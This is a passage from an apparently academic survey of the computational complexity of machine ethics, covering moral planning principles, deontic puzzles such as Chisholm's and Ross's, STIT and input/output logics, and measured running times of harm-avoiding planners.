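The printed proof contains two slips. First, **G** brings about the harmful fact instead of removing it. No action could then remove the harm, so every plan of this kind would be permissible, whatever the statements were. The last line also has "impermissibility" where it should have "permissibility", which is what the argument shows to be co-NP-hard. With both slips corrected, the argument supports the theorem.

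### Is deontology cheaper than utilitarianism?

The results seem to show that it is, and Stenseke reports that many researchers in machine ethics hold this view. But small changes to a definition can move a principle into a different class.

Checking the do-no-harm principle is co-NP-complete if the principle forbids an agent from undoing its own good deeds, but takes only polynomial time if it allows this. Lindner and colleagues forbid it, so they test every subset of a plan's actions to catch plans that remove a harm and then bring it back, such as giving a patient oxygen and then taking it away. A program that compared the plan only with doing nothing would permit this, since the patient would have had no oxygen anyway. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 proposal accepts a harm in the final state if it was already there at the start, so a program can check it by running the plan once and comparing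 the initial and final states.

Utilitarianism requires less computation if a plan has to be compared only with alternatives of limited length, for example those no longer than the plan itself. Any better plan is then short enough to serve as evidence that the original fails, which puts the problem in co-NP, alongside do-no-harm. This restriction is reasonable for a robot that has to act within a few minutes.

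Deontology requires more computation if the program has to work out the labels itself. Suppose a robot has a duty never to do anything that would make it impossible to keep a promise. This duty doesn't depend on which outcome is best, but to apply it, the program must determine after each action whether the promised result is still reachable. That is a planning problem and therefore PSPACE-complete. Lindner and colleagues' deontological check avoids this work because the modeller supplies the labels. Double effect, which most philosophers would also consider non-consequentialist, is co-NP-complete in their analysis.

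An older study seems to contradict their results. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined what an action must do to satisfy hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long it takes to determine whether it does. Hedonism was the least complex, while consequentialism and deontology belonged to equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius report that both needed exponential time in the worst case, and describe this as a conflict with the later findings.

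The results for consequentialism are compatible, because a program can solve any problem in PSPACE in exponential time. The results for deontology differ: Reynolds found exponential time, while Lindner and colleagues found linear time. This difference probably comes from the input each analysis assumes. Lindner and colleagues' program receives a finished plan and a label for every action, so it only has to read them. Reynolds's result would make sense if the program had to establish that an action satisfies the agent's duties.

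Stenseke cautions more generally against comparing how fast different moral theories solve the same problem, such as the trolley problem, because the problem's description often determines which theories can be applied. For instance, if it lists obligations but no outcomes, a deontologist can reach a verdict but a utilitarian cannot. He therefore analyses each problem as formulated under a particular theory, and leaves open which algorithm solves it.

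On this approach, the utilitarian problem in the table is harder than the deontological one, but they are different problems. Finding out whether a cake is the best in town takes longer than finding out whether it contains nuts, but that is no reason to check for nuts if one wants the best cake. Each complexity result applies to a particular formalized question, and each theory allows many such questions.

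### From single actions to an uncertain world

Stenseke begins his analysis of consequentialism with a very easy problem. An agent has to choose one of *n* actions, and an *oracle* gives it the value of each outcome in a single step. Finding the best action takes 3 + 5*n* steps. As with deontology earlier, consequentialism requires little computation here because the input already contains the moral information.

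The problem becomes harder when the agent can combine actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of the values of its actions. Two drugs may each help a patient but kill her if she takes both. The agent therefore has to query the oracle about every combination and, if order matters, every ordering of each combination.

| What the agent may do | Outcomes to compare with 4 actions | Outcomes to compare with 10 actions |
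| --- | --- | --- |
| One action | 4 | 10 |
| One or two actions, order irrelevant | 10 | 55 |
| Any number of different actions, order irrelevant | 15 | 1,023 |
| Any number of different actions, order relevant | 64 | 9,864,100 |

Real agents have no oracle and must estimate what their actions will cause. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which events depend on which others and how probable they are. In general, calculating probabilities in such a network is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even approximately. But if the events form a chain, each depending only on the one before, the calculation takes polynomial time. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means no program can do it in every case.

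Stenseke finds that moral rules also vary in how much computation they need. A program can apply a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" in a single step if it has stored an answer for every situation. This saves time but can take a lot of memory, because just 30 yes-or-no features distinguish 1.07 billion situations. The program must also recognize which situation it is in.

He also analyses versions of the Golden Rule. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions and 50 preferences. If it asks only whether it would like others to treat it in a given way, it makes at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 comparisons. This version has absurd results, such as forbidding a judge to send anyone to prison because he would not want to go there himself. If the agent considers the preferences of 1,000 other people instead, it makes a million comparisons, which is still trivial for a computer. Finding out what 1,000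 people want is the hard part, and the complexity analysis assumes that the agent already knows this.

Discovering the best moral rules for a society can take a lot of computation, even if following them takes little. Stenseke compares general moral rules to equilibria in game theory, which are sets of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Finding an equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard.

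Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if a perfect machine must find the exact answer in every possible case, since the undecidable problems rule that out even if P equals NP. But a machine could fail this very demanding standard and still handle every case that a hospital will ever give it, and Stenseke says that intractability need not be a serious problem for small inputs.

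### Rules as stored calculations

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much work rules can save. They simulated an environment with ten situations, each offering several actions whose consequences had random values between −40 and +40. The agent did not know these values until it had tried the actions. The researchers ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted their steps:

- *ConsExplore* tries every action in a situation, then compares all the results each time and takes the best.
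- *ConsExploit* takes the first action it knows to have a positive value, and tries a new one if it finds none.
- *ConsExploreDeo* explores like ConsExplore, but once it has found the best action, it stores a rule of the form "in this situation, do that".

ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but produced outcomes that were only good enough. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal values as ConsExplore with one twentieth of the resources. Stenseke and Balkenius describe the stored rules as deontological and compare the result to rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences.

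The comparison with rule consequentialism is better because every rule in the experiment stores the result of a calculation about consequences. The experiment shows how a rule that takes little computation to apply can depend on a lot of earlier computation. The experiment also depends on the same ten situations recurring with the same values. In a new situation, the agent would have no rule and would have to explore, which means trying the −40 action to find out how bad it is. Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that exploration is viable only if no action has devastating consequences.

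### Finding a plan

So far, the agent has mostly started with a plan or a list of options. A robot usually has to find a plan first, which removes much of deontology's computational advantage. A deontological robot can remove every bad action from the set it can perform and give the rest to an ordinary planner. This is easy to program, but planning is itself PSPACE-complete.

If nothing in a task has moral value, the other five principles permit every plan that reaches the goal, so finding a permissible plan is the same as finding a plan. Double effect also requires a good goal, but a programmer can give the goal a positive value. For all six principles, finding a permissible plan that reaches the goal is therefore at least as hard as planning in the worst case.

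Planning with ranked values makes it especially easy to separate the computation needed to compare plans from the computation needed to search for them. The programmer writes each value as a formula of temporal logic and ranks the values by priority. A care robot might rank "never injure anyone" above "never lie", and both above "serve the tea at some point". The formulas cover the whole course of a plan, so an injury that heals before the end still violates the first value.

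To compare two finished plans, the program runs both, notes which values each one satisfies, and prefers the plan that does better at the highest rank on which they differ. This takes polynomial time. Confirming that no possible plan is better than a given one requires a search, and this problem is PSPACE-complete. That is true even if all the values are duties, because the difficulty comes from looking for the best plan. A deontologist who wants a robot to fulfil its duties as well as possible therefore faces the same worst-case complexity as a utilitarian.

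### Measured running times

In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) measured how long a program takes on ordinary problems when it must follow do-no-harm, which worst-case results do not show. He added a cat and a railway line to Sokoban. The cat dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. The program must solve the puzzle without causing avoidable harm.

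Benninger compared an ordinary planner, which ignores harm, with several moral ones. One moral planner searches as usual and applies the do-no-harm check only to complete solutions. Another also checks partial plans along the way, so that it can steer away from harm early. These are the results when the planners used a standard method of estimating the distance to the goal:

| Puzzle | Moves, ignoring harm | Moves, avoiding harm | Ordinary planner | Checks complete solutions | Also checks partial plans |
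| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 s | 0.010 s | 0.015 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.040 s | 0.679 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | 0.629 s | 0.254 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | 809 s | over 1 hour |

Puzzles 3 and 4 have the same layout, and the permissible solution takes 22 moves in both. The only difference is that puzzle 4 begins with a train crash that the player cannot prevent. In puzzle 3, the final state contains no harm, so the program accepts the plan without testing any subset of its actions. In puzzle 4, the final state includes the crash, so the program tests all 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets of the plan to confirm that the player did not cause it.

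Rejecting bad plans was fast by comparison. In puzzle 4, the planner that checks only complete solutions rejected more than 5,600 of them before it found a permissible one. For each solution, it first tested what would have happened if the player had done nothing. The cat would usually have survived, so the planner rejected the solution without further tests. It therefore spent most of its time confirming that the permissible plan did not cause a harm unrelated to it. This is likely to matter outside puzzles, since a robot in a hospital or at the scene of an accident will often work amid harms that it did not cause.

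If nearly all of the 809 seconds went into this final check, the program tested about 5,000 subsets a second. At that rate, checking a plan of 10 actions would take a fraction of a second, one of 30 actions about two and a half days, and one of 40 actions nearly seven years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more actions in the same time. Do-no-harm is therefore practical for a robot with short plans, despite its complexity class, but faster hardware will not help much with long ones.

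The running times also depended on how Benninger wrote the actions. For the measurements, he wrote each move with its starting square, as in "move right from square 1 to square 2". If the program skips an earlier move to see what would have happened, the player is on a different square and the later moves no longer apply. The program may then miss a version of the plan that would have prevented a crash, and permit a plan that do-no-harm forbids.

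Benninger also wrote a version without this fault, in which the action is "move right". With this version, the planner found a permissible solution to a small example, but translating the problem into its internal format took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. He estimated that translating the harder puzzles would take several hours for each planner, so he ran the measurements on the faulty version. Another planner translated both versions without this delay, which suggests that the software caused it, not the moral principle.

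## What richer logics add and what they cost

A care robot that promised to arrive at noon but arrives at one should probably apologise. None of the six planning principles covers this duty, because they judge whether a plan is permissible, not what an agent should do after carrying out an impermissible one. Deontic logics can state such duties, and logicians have extended these logics to cover many more. The extensions often require more computation, and for some, no program can answer every question that can be posed in the logic.

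### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed the first plausible deontic logic in 1951. The system that logicians now call standard deontic logic adds one operator, ○ ("it ought to be that"), to ordinary propositional logic. *A* is forbidden if ○¬*A*, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Besides the truths of propositional logic, the system has two axioms and two rules:

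- **K**: ○(*A* → *B*) → (○*A* → ○*B*). If it ought to be that *A* implies *B*, and it ought to be that *A*, then it ought to be that *B*.
- **D**: ○*A* → ¬○¬*A*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Modus ponens**: from *A* and *A* → *B*, infer *B*.
- **Necessitation**: if *A* is a theorem, so is ○*A*.

On the possible-worlds reading introduced with LogiKEy, ○*A* means that *A* holds in every ideal alternative, so axiom D amounts to assuming that there is always at least one such alternative. Necessitation has the odd result that it ought to be that Jones either goes or doesn't go. *Deontic Logic* concedes that it is hard to find a sense in which a logical truth is obligatory, but suggests reading ○*A* as "*A* follows from what the norms in force require".

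Deciding whether a formula of this logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, as is planning. The difficulty comes from nesting obligations inside other obligations. Without nesting, the problem drops to NP-complete, because a model needs only about one ideal alternative for each permission in the formula.

### Ross's letter

The legal philosopher Alf Ross found a puzzle that arises from necessitation and K. Suppose Anna ought to mail a letter. Let *m* stand for "Anna mails the letter" and *b* for "Anna burns it".

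1. If Anna mails the letter, she mails it or burns it. This is a logical truth: *m* → (*m* ∨ *b*).
2. By necessitation, ○(*m* → (*m* ∨ *b*)).
3. By K, ○*m* → ○(*m* ∨ *b*).

So Anna ought to mail the letter or burn it, and if she burns it, she can claim to have done something she ought to do. One can reply that the conclusion is harmless because it means only that she mails or burns the letter in every ideal alternative, which she does by mailing it in all of them. She still has her original duty to mail it. This reply is good as long as the program retains that original duty. But if the program passes only the derived duty to a second robot, that robot may choose whichever option is easier.

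### What to do after breaking a duty

The earlier surgery example was a version of Chisholm's puzzle. The original is about a man called Jones whose neighbours need help. Here *h* means "Jones goes to help" and *t* means "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. It ought to be that Jones goes: ○*h*.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: ○(*h* → *t*).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*h* → ○¬*t*.
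4. He doesn't go: ¬*h*.

The first two formulas imply ○*t* by K, and the last two imply ○¬*t* by modus ponens. Axiom D rules out having both, so the formulas contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes each inference as "detaching" an obligation from a conditional, the first using another obligation and the second using a fact.

One could try writing the conditionals differently.

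| "If he goes, he ought to tell them" | "If he doesn't go, he ought not to" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ○(*h* → *t*) | ¬*h* → ○¬*t* | contradiction |
| *h* → ○*t* | ¬*h* → ○¬*t* | consistent, but *h* → ○*t* follows from ¬*h* |
| ○(*h* → *t*) | ○(¬*h* → ¬*t*) | consistent, but ○(¬*h* → ¬*t*) follows from ○*h* |
| *h* → ○*t* | ○(¬*h* → ¬*t*) | consistent, but both conditionals are redundant |

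*Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) points out that the sentences are then no longer independent, and that a redundant sentence has lost its meaning. Propositional logic counts any conditional with a false if-part as true. Since Jones stays at home, *h* → ○*t* is true, but so is "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". Similarly, Jones goes in every ideal alternative, so ○(¬*h* → ¬*t*) and ○(¬*h* → *t*) are both true. The logic then gives him no guidance about what to do at home.

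Giving up axiom D doesn't help much either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the formulas would be consistent but would still imply both ○*t* and ○¬*t*, so everything would be both obligatory and forbidden. Another problem arises when someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. The logic combines the two duties, so the person ought to keep the promise *and* apologise for not keeping it, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

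### Why logicians use puzzles as tests

These puzzles can be used to test a logic as programmers test software, on cases where the right answer is already known. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that Chisholm's four sentences are consistent and independent, so a logic that implies otherwise is at fault whichever moral theory one accepts.

A failure also shows where to look for the fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* groups the puzzles by the principle each one tests. Ross's puzzle tests the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, while Chisholm's tests how a logic represents conditional duties.

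The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine requirements that José Carmo and Andrew Jones set for a solution to Chisholm's puzzle. The formulas must be consistent and independent, the two conditionals must have the same form, and the logic must be able to record that someone has broken a duty. It must also avoid the pragmatic oddity and handle cases in which time plays no part. For example, suppose that people ought not to have a dog, that anyone who has a dog ought to put up a warning sign, and that someone has a dog. Both duties apply at the same time, so one can't solve this case by saying that duties change, as one might in Chisholm's puzzle once it is too late for the man to go.

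Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, since researchers can design a logic around the famous puzzles.

### Conditional duties and exceptions

The most direct remedy is to add an operator for conditional obligation. ○(*B*/*A*) means that *B* holds in the best situations in which *A* holds. Suppose the best situation is that Jones goes (*h*) and tells his neighbours (*t*), the next best is that he does neither, and the other two are worse. Then ○(*h*/⊤), ○(*t*/*h*) and ○(¬*t*/¬*h*) are all true, where ⊤ is any logical truth. All three are consistent with his staying at home. The logic can now distinguish what is best from what is best after something has gone wrong. This requires surprisingly little computation. Agata Ciabattoni, Nicola Olivetti and Xavier Parent showed in 2022 that validity in a basic logic of this kind is in co-NP, like validity in propositional logic.

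The drawback is that ○(¬*t*/¬*h*) and ¬*h* no longer imply ○¬*t*. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) count it as a weakness of such logics that concrete duties are difficult to derive from conditional norms. A robot in Jones's position would have a rule for its situation but could not derive from it what it ought to do.

Carmo and Jones restore the step by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. Someone who has decided to break a promise *ideally* ought to keep it and not apologise, but *actually* ought to apologise. Their logic meets all nine requirements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, since nobody can follow both. Choosing the actual one is awkward because what a person actually ought to do depends partly on what she has decided, so deciding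 to break the promise replaces her duty to keep it with a duty to apologise.

Rules with exceptions also distinguish a duty that doesn't apply from a duty that someone breaks. An ambulance driver who passes a red light in an emergency hasn't broken the duty to stop, because that duty doesn't apply. For answer set programs without variables or "or" in their conclusions, deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete. The corresponding problem for default logic is harder, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A program that could answer every NP question instantly would still face an NP-style search, because it has to find a set of defaults and also confirm that nothing defeats it.

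### Norms as pairs of inputs and outputs

Input/output logic keeps norms separate from statements that can be true or false. A norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), which means that *x* ought to hold given *a*. If one writes "do not kill" as an ordinary implication and someone kills, the premises contradict each other. With the pair (⊤, *no killing*), the killing violates the norm without causing a contradiction.

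Versions of input/output logic differ in how they derive duties. In *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, Steen (2025) gives three norms as an example: a driver who parks ought to get a ticket or a fine, a driver with a ticket ought to pay, and a driver with a fine ought to pay. The simplest version derives only that a driver who parks ought to get a ticket or a fine. Deriving that the driver ought to pay requires a version that both reuses outputs as inputs and allows reasoning by cases.

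In Chisholm's puzzle, feeding outputs back in again leads to a contradiction. *Constrained* input/output logic avoids this by using only the largest sets of norms whose outputs are consistent with given constraints, here the facts. Jones stayed at home, so the logic excludes the norm that he ought to go and derives that he ought not to tell his neighbours. The output no longer includes his duty to go, even though he broke it and was not excused from it.

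Steen's program, *rio*, turns this reasoning into a series of queries to a propositional solver. Earlier methods checked whether a given duty follows from the norms. *Rio* instead computes a finite list from which all the duties follow, so a robot doesn't need a candidate duty to check.

For the simple version with 30 norms, *rio* sends the solver 30 queries. If outputs become inputs but there is no reasoning by cases, it sends at most 465. Reasoning by cases can require exponentially many queries. With constraints, the program may have to test nearly all of the roughly one billion sets of norms. This fits the known complexity, since checking a single duty is co-NP-complete in the four basic versions without constraints and on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy with them. Steen gives no running times and leaves a large evaluation to future work because there are few benchmark problems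 and no rival programs.

Steen applies *rio* to a real dispute. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling on a bond-buying programme, arguing that the ruling was methodologically unsound. Steen writes the dispute as nine norms and a set of facts, which produce a contradiction unless constraints are added. With constraints, *rio* derives that the German court must follow the ruling if it is sound, but not whether the ruling is sound. The German court must not follow the ruling if the user ranks that court's norms about soundness higher, and must follow it if the user ranks the European court's higher. *Rio* can therefore show that the outcome depends on this ranking, but the user has to supply it.

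### Agency and time

"It ought to be that the patient eats" leaves open who must feed her. STIT logics, named after "sees to it that", add an operator [*i*]*A*, which means that agent *i*'s present choice guarantees *A* whatever the others do. This is also true of anything inevitable, so if today is Tuesday, every agent sees to it that it is Tuesday. The *deliberative* version therefore adds that *A* was avoidable:

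[*i*]*A* ∧ ¬□*A*,

where □*A* means that *A* is settled whatever anyone chooses. A program can then distinguish bringing about a death from being present at one that nobody could prevent.

STIT logics assume that agents choose independently, so every combination of their choices is possible. With two agents, it follows that "agent 1 sees to it that agent 0 sees to it that *A*" is equivalent to "*A* is settled". Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) use this equivalence to simplify the logic in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*. It means that a doctor cannot see to it that a nurse sees to it that a patient gets a drug, unless the patient would get it whatever anyone did. Responsibility for giving orders therefore has to be represented some other way.

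Balbiani and colleagues also determined how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true. Their language has the propositional connectives, □ and an operator for each individual agent, but no obligations or time. The problem is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with two or more. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in exponential time. No program can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time in every case, even if P equals NP. Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber showed in 2008 that the problem is undecidable if the language has an operator for every *group* of agents and there are at least three agents.

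Lyon and van Berkel add Horty's "agent *i* ought to see to it that" to the language for individuals. An earlier program could verify proofs in Horty's logic but had no proof search that was guaranteed to halt. Lyon and van Berkel's 2024 procedure always halts, with either a proof or a counter-model that a person can inspect. In the example of Jade, a cyclist, it can determine whether she has a duty to keep left, whether riding on the right complies with her duties, and whether she can still fulfil them all together. Adding obligations cannot make the multi-agent problem easier, because counting every choice as optimal turns any STIT model into a model with obligations.

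Adding time to a logic lets it express deadlines and lasting duties. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add operators for "at the next moment", "until" and the joint action of all agents. Their logic can also express legal power, the ability to change duties. For example, a buyer who has been offered a phone can make it so that, at the next moment, she must pay and the seller must hand over the phone.

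A borrower may have to pay interest until he repays a loan. Rong and Ding's basic "until" implies that he eventually repays it. The obvious formula for this duty is therefore false if he never repays, even though he must still pay interest. A programmer can define a weaker "until" that doesn't imply repayment.

| What the language contains | Deciding whether a formula can be true |
| --- | --- |
| Choices of one agent | NP-complete |
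| Individual choices of two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Choices of every group, with three or more agents | undecidable |
| Individual choices and obligations | decidable |
| Individual choices, joint choices of all agents, obligations and time | decidable |
| Individual choices and time | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

Rong and Ding cite the last result, which uses a somewhat different model of time from theirs. Under that result, running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when *n* = 10. Rong and Ding's own logic is decidable even though it includes joint action by all agents, so the undecidability in the third row seems to come from groups larger than one agent but smaller than the whole.

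### Belief

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic lets norms depend on what an agent believes. "Do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" differs from "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", because a car that moves right while unsure whether there is a cyclist breaks only the second norm.

In their main example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. One norm requires the car to move right in that case, and breaking it carries a penalty of 1. Another forbids moving right if there is a cyclist, and breaking that carries a penalty of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

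| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case the car must consider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car should stay given its beliefs, but moving right is better if there is actually no cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives always agree if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. They therefore rewrite the norms so that the car must move right only if it does not consider a cyclist possible.

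But the rewriting changes what the norm protects. A car that wrongly concludes that no cyclist is present and hits one would break neither of the new norms, so even the score based on the actual facts would be zero. The proof avoids this case only by assuming that the car's beliefs are true.

Engesser and Ciabattoni keep the computation manageable by allowing obligations only for simple statements, not for combinations with "and" or "or". This blocks Ross's inference, because "ought to mail or burn" can't be written as a single duty, but it also rules out "ought to call the doctor or the nurse". Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete without beliefs, and they conjecture that it is PSPACE-complete with them. If every norm depends only on the agent's beliefs, a program can quickly translate the problem of finding the lowest-penalty decision into MaxSAT, a standard optimization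 problem that is NP-hard but has good solvers. They have not yet implemented the translation, so there are no running times.

### Quantifiers and higher-order logic

Quantifiers distinguish two duties that Kantians in particular want to keep apart:

- ∃*x* ○*help*(*x*): there is someone whom Jones ought to help.
- ○∃*x* *help*(*x*): Jones ought to help someone or other.

With the first, a particular person can complain if Jones doesn't help her. With the second, perhaps nobody can.

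Unrestricted first-order logic is undecidable. If a conclusion follows, a suitable prover will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the prover may run forever. A hospital with 40 patients can avoid this by replacing each rule with all its instances, but a rule about any three patients then becomes 64,000 instances. Legal texts also need quantifiers. According to Steen, a first-order version of input/output logic already encodes much of the EU's data protection regulation, but *rio* cannot yet handle quantifiers.

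Higher-order logic also quantifies over properties, so it can express the claim that if an act is wrong, it has some general property that makes every act with that property wrong, whoever performs it. This is a claim about what any moral theory must be like, and LogiKEy's users can compare theories within the same logic. However, no proof system can prove every truth of higher-order logic on its standard interpretation. Its coverage of other logics is also uneven in practice. Steen reports a translation for two versions of input/output logic, but none for the other versions or for reasoning with constraints.

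### Letting a program compare the logics

With so many logics available, someone has to choose between them. In 2011 the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed that robots could help to do this. His example starts from five principles that Ernst Mally published in 1926 in the first formal deontic logic. Mally's system had a disastrous flaw, since it implied that something ought to be so exactly when it is so. Lokhorst kept the principles and varied the underlying logic of "if … then", trying seven alternatives. He judged each by four formulas:

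- *A* → ○*A*: whatever is the case is obligatory (unwanted).
- ○*A* → *A*: whatever is obligatory is the case (unwanted).
- ○(*A* ∨ *B*) → (○*A* ∨ ○*B*): a duty to do one of two things is always a duty to do a particular one (unwanted).
- ○*A* → ¬○¬*A*: obligations never conflict (wanted).

A theorem prover and a program that looks for counterexamples work on each formula at the same time, until one of them succeeds. Only one of the seven logics passed, a variant of relevance logic called KR. (Relevance logicians want "if *A*, then *B*" to hold only where *A* has some bearing on *B*.)

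The result depends heavily on the criteria. Lokhorst suggests a fifth test, that a logic should contain no is-ought fallacies, which are theorems in which a purely factual statement implies that something factual is obligatory or permitted. He reports that only the relevance logic R passes. But R fails the test about conflicts, so none of the seven logics passes all five tests. Standard deontic logic passes the original four, despite its trouble with Ross's letter and Chisholm's Jones, but fails the fifth because it implies that if it is raining, it ought to be that Jones either goes or doesn't go.

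The new criterion is also harder to check automatically. Each of the original four concerns a single formula, while freedom from is-ought fallacies concerns infinitely many. A program can therefore show that a logic fails by finding one fallacy, but showing that a logic passes requires a general argument.

### Using an undecidable logic

R and KR are both undecidable, so Lokhorst's program might have waited forever for an answer about them. He acknowledges that such a wait would be fatal for a robot in a hospital, but it did not happen in any of his tests. The prover was slowest on one of the decidable logics, where it took several hours to find two proofs of about a hundred lines each.

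This supports the earlier reply to Stenseke's argument about perfect moral machines, that a hospital only needs answers to its own questions. Decidability guarantees an answer eventually, but that is little help if the answer comes too late to treat the patient.

The reply works best when the robot needs a proof before it acts, as Bringsjord and colleagues recommend. An engineer can then set a time limit and have the robot refrain if the prover finds no proof in that time. This default is reasonable when the action is ending someone's life support, but dangerous when it is delivering a painkiller, because leaving the patient in pain is also a harm.

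Rules with exceptions are less suited to this approach. If lying is impermissible unless the listener is a murderer, the program must establish that it cannot derive the exception before it concludes that a particular lie is impermissible. In an undecidable logic, it may never establish this. If it treats a timeout as proof that there is no exception, it may classify a lie as impermissible when its rules permit it.

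## Trade-offs among the criteria

An undecidable logic offers a richer language, but a search for a proof in it may be slow or never finish. Other criteria conflict in similar ways, so improving a method in one respect often makes it worse in another.

### Expressive power and speed

The hospital example of Bringsjord and colleagues is easy for a prover partly because its ethical codes are so narrow. They name two robots and one questionable action for each, which leaves only four possible outcomes. A real hospital would want something closer to Asimov's first law, and the researchers explain in a footnote that even this law needs a more expressive logic. Their formula is roughly

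∀*x* ∀*y* ∀*p* ((Robot(*x*) ∧ Human(*y*)) → (Injurious(*p*, *y*) → *x* ought to see to it that ¬*p*)).

Since *p* can be any state of affairs, the rule also covers injuries that nobody thought to list, but it gives a prover many more possibilities to search.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this tension but are optimistic. They estimate that a robot would need at most about four million formulas, and think that provers can already reason over that many fast enough. But the number of formulas is a poor guide to how long the reasoning takes. Looking up one fact among four million is quick, whereas the do-no-harm check on a single plan of 40 actions would take years at the speed of Benninger's program.

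Benzmüller and colleagues answer the related worry that higher-order logic is too powerful to be practical by pointing out that simple questions stay simple in it. For example, LogiKEy translates "it ought to be that *A* and *B*" into the claim that *A* and *B* both hold in every ideal alternative. This claim belongs to a decidable part of first-order logic, and Isabelle can pass it to fast specialized solvers. Users therefore lose speed mainly when they need the features that higher-order logic adds. But they lose the general guarantee of an answer, and they may not notice when an extra quantifier takes a formula outside the decidable part.

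### Neutrality and simplicity

The logic that Lindner and Möllney use to extract reasons is deliberately simple. It can express that a fact is good, bad or neutral, and that one fact causes another. This is enough for the deontological and do-no-harm principles. A utilitarian also needs to compare the utilities of different outcomes, which this version of the logic can't do in general. Nor can it express that two actions *together* cause something, as when a lamp and a candle each light the same room.

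The planning language of Lindner and colleagues supports six principles, but it requires more information from the modeller. In the footbridge case, a program that only checks labels needs one number, the −1 for pushing. A model that both utilitarians and defenders of double effect can use must also include the goal, the trolley's movement and four values for survival and death. Programmers can get any of these entries wrong, and readers have to understand them all. Most of this work would be wasted for a robot lawnmower whose only moral rule is never to run over an animal.

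LogiKEy is even more neutral because its users can change the logic as well as the theory. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that people who work on the logic need to know higher-order logic and the embedding technique. They provide examples to copy and report successful student projects from bachelor's to doctoral level. The projects are good evidence that computer science students can learn the method, but not that hospital staff could.

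### Faithfulness and readability

The easiest way to encode that false promises are wrong is to label them as bad. Anyone can read the label, but it omits Kant's reason. Olson's logic, FULL, keeps more of that reason by deriving that the maxim of promising falsely defeats its own purpose. But to follow the derivation, a reader has to understand the universalized maxim, three background facts and five steps. Olson plans to correct the derivation by replacing "nobody makes false promises" with "few people do", which would make it more faithful to Kant but harder to read.

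But comprehensibility also includes being able to predict further verdicts, and faithfulness may help with that. Suppose a hospital robot could get a drug faster by forging a doctor's note. If nobody has labelled forgery, someone who has read only the list of labels can't tell whether the robot would do it, but someone who understands the Kantian test could work out that forged notes are effective only while pharmacists trust notes, and so predict that the robot wouldn't forge one. Faithfulness and comprehensibility therefore conflict most clearly when people need to understand one verdict quickly, and less when they need to anticipate many. Designers can also recover some readability without simplifying the theory, since good English translations helped people in the shopping robot experiment.

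### The work of finding a short explanation

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be short. A sufficient reason is *subset-minimal* if removing any part would make it insufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no other sufficient reason has fewer parts.

For example, suppose a treatment is permissible if the patient agreed to it in advance, or if she is unconscious and her life is in danger. All three facts hold. "She is unconscious and in danger" is subset-minimal, because neither fact is sufficient alone. "She agreed in advance" is also sufficient, and it is shorter.

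To find a subset-minimal reason, a program can start with all the facts and try removing them one at a time, keeping a fact only if the verdict is no longer guaranteed without it. With 30 facts, this takes 30 tests. The result depends on the order of removal, and if the program removes the patient's agreement first, it ends up with the longer reason. To be sure of finding the shortest reason, it may have to check about a billion sets of facts.

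The difficulty of the tests depends on how the rule is written. For a decision tree, which is a series of questions leading to a verdict, Bassan and colleagues report that a program can find a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time, but that finding the shortest reason is NP-hard. For neural networks, finding the shortest reason is at least as hard as any problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The program has to search for a small set and confirm that nothing outside it could change the verdict.

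Finding even one subset-minimal reason is hard if rules can take any form. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives a short argument for this. If a rule permits everything, no fact has to hold for an action to be permissible, so the only subset-minimal reason is the empty one. A program that could always find a subset-minimal reason quickly could therefore also quickly check whether a formula is always true, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

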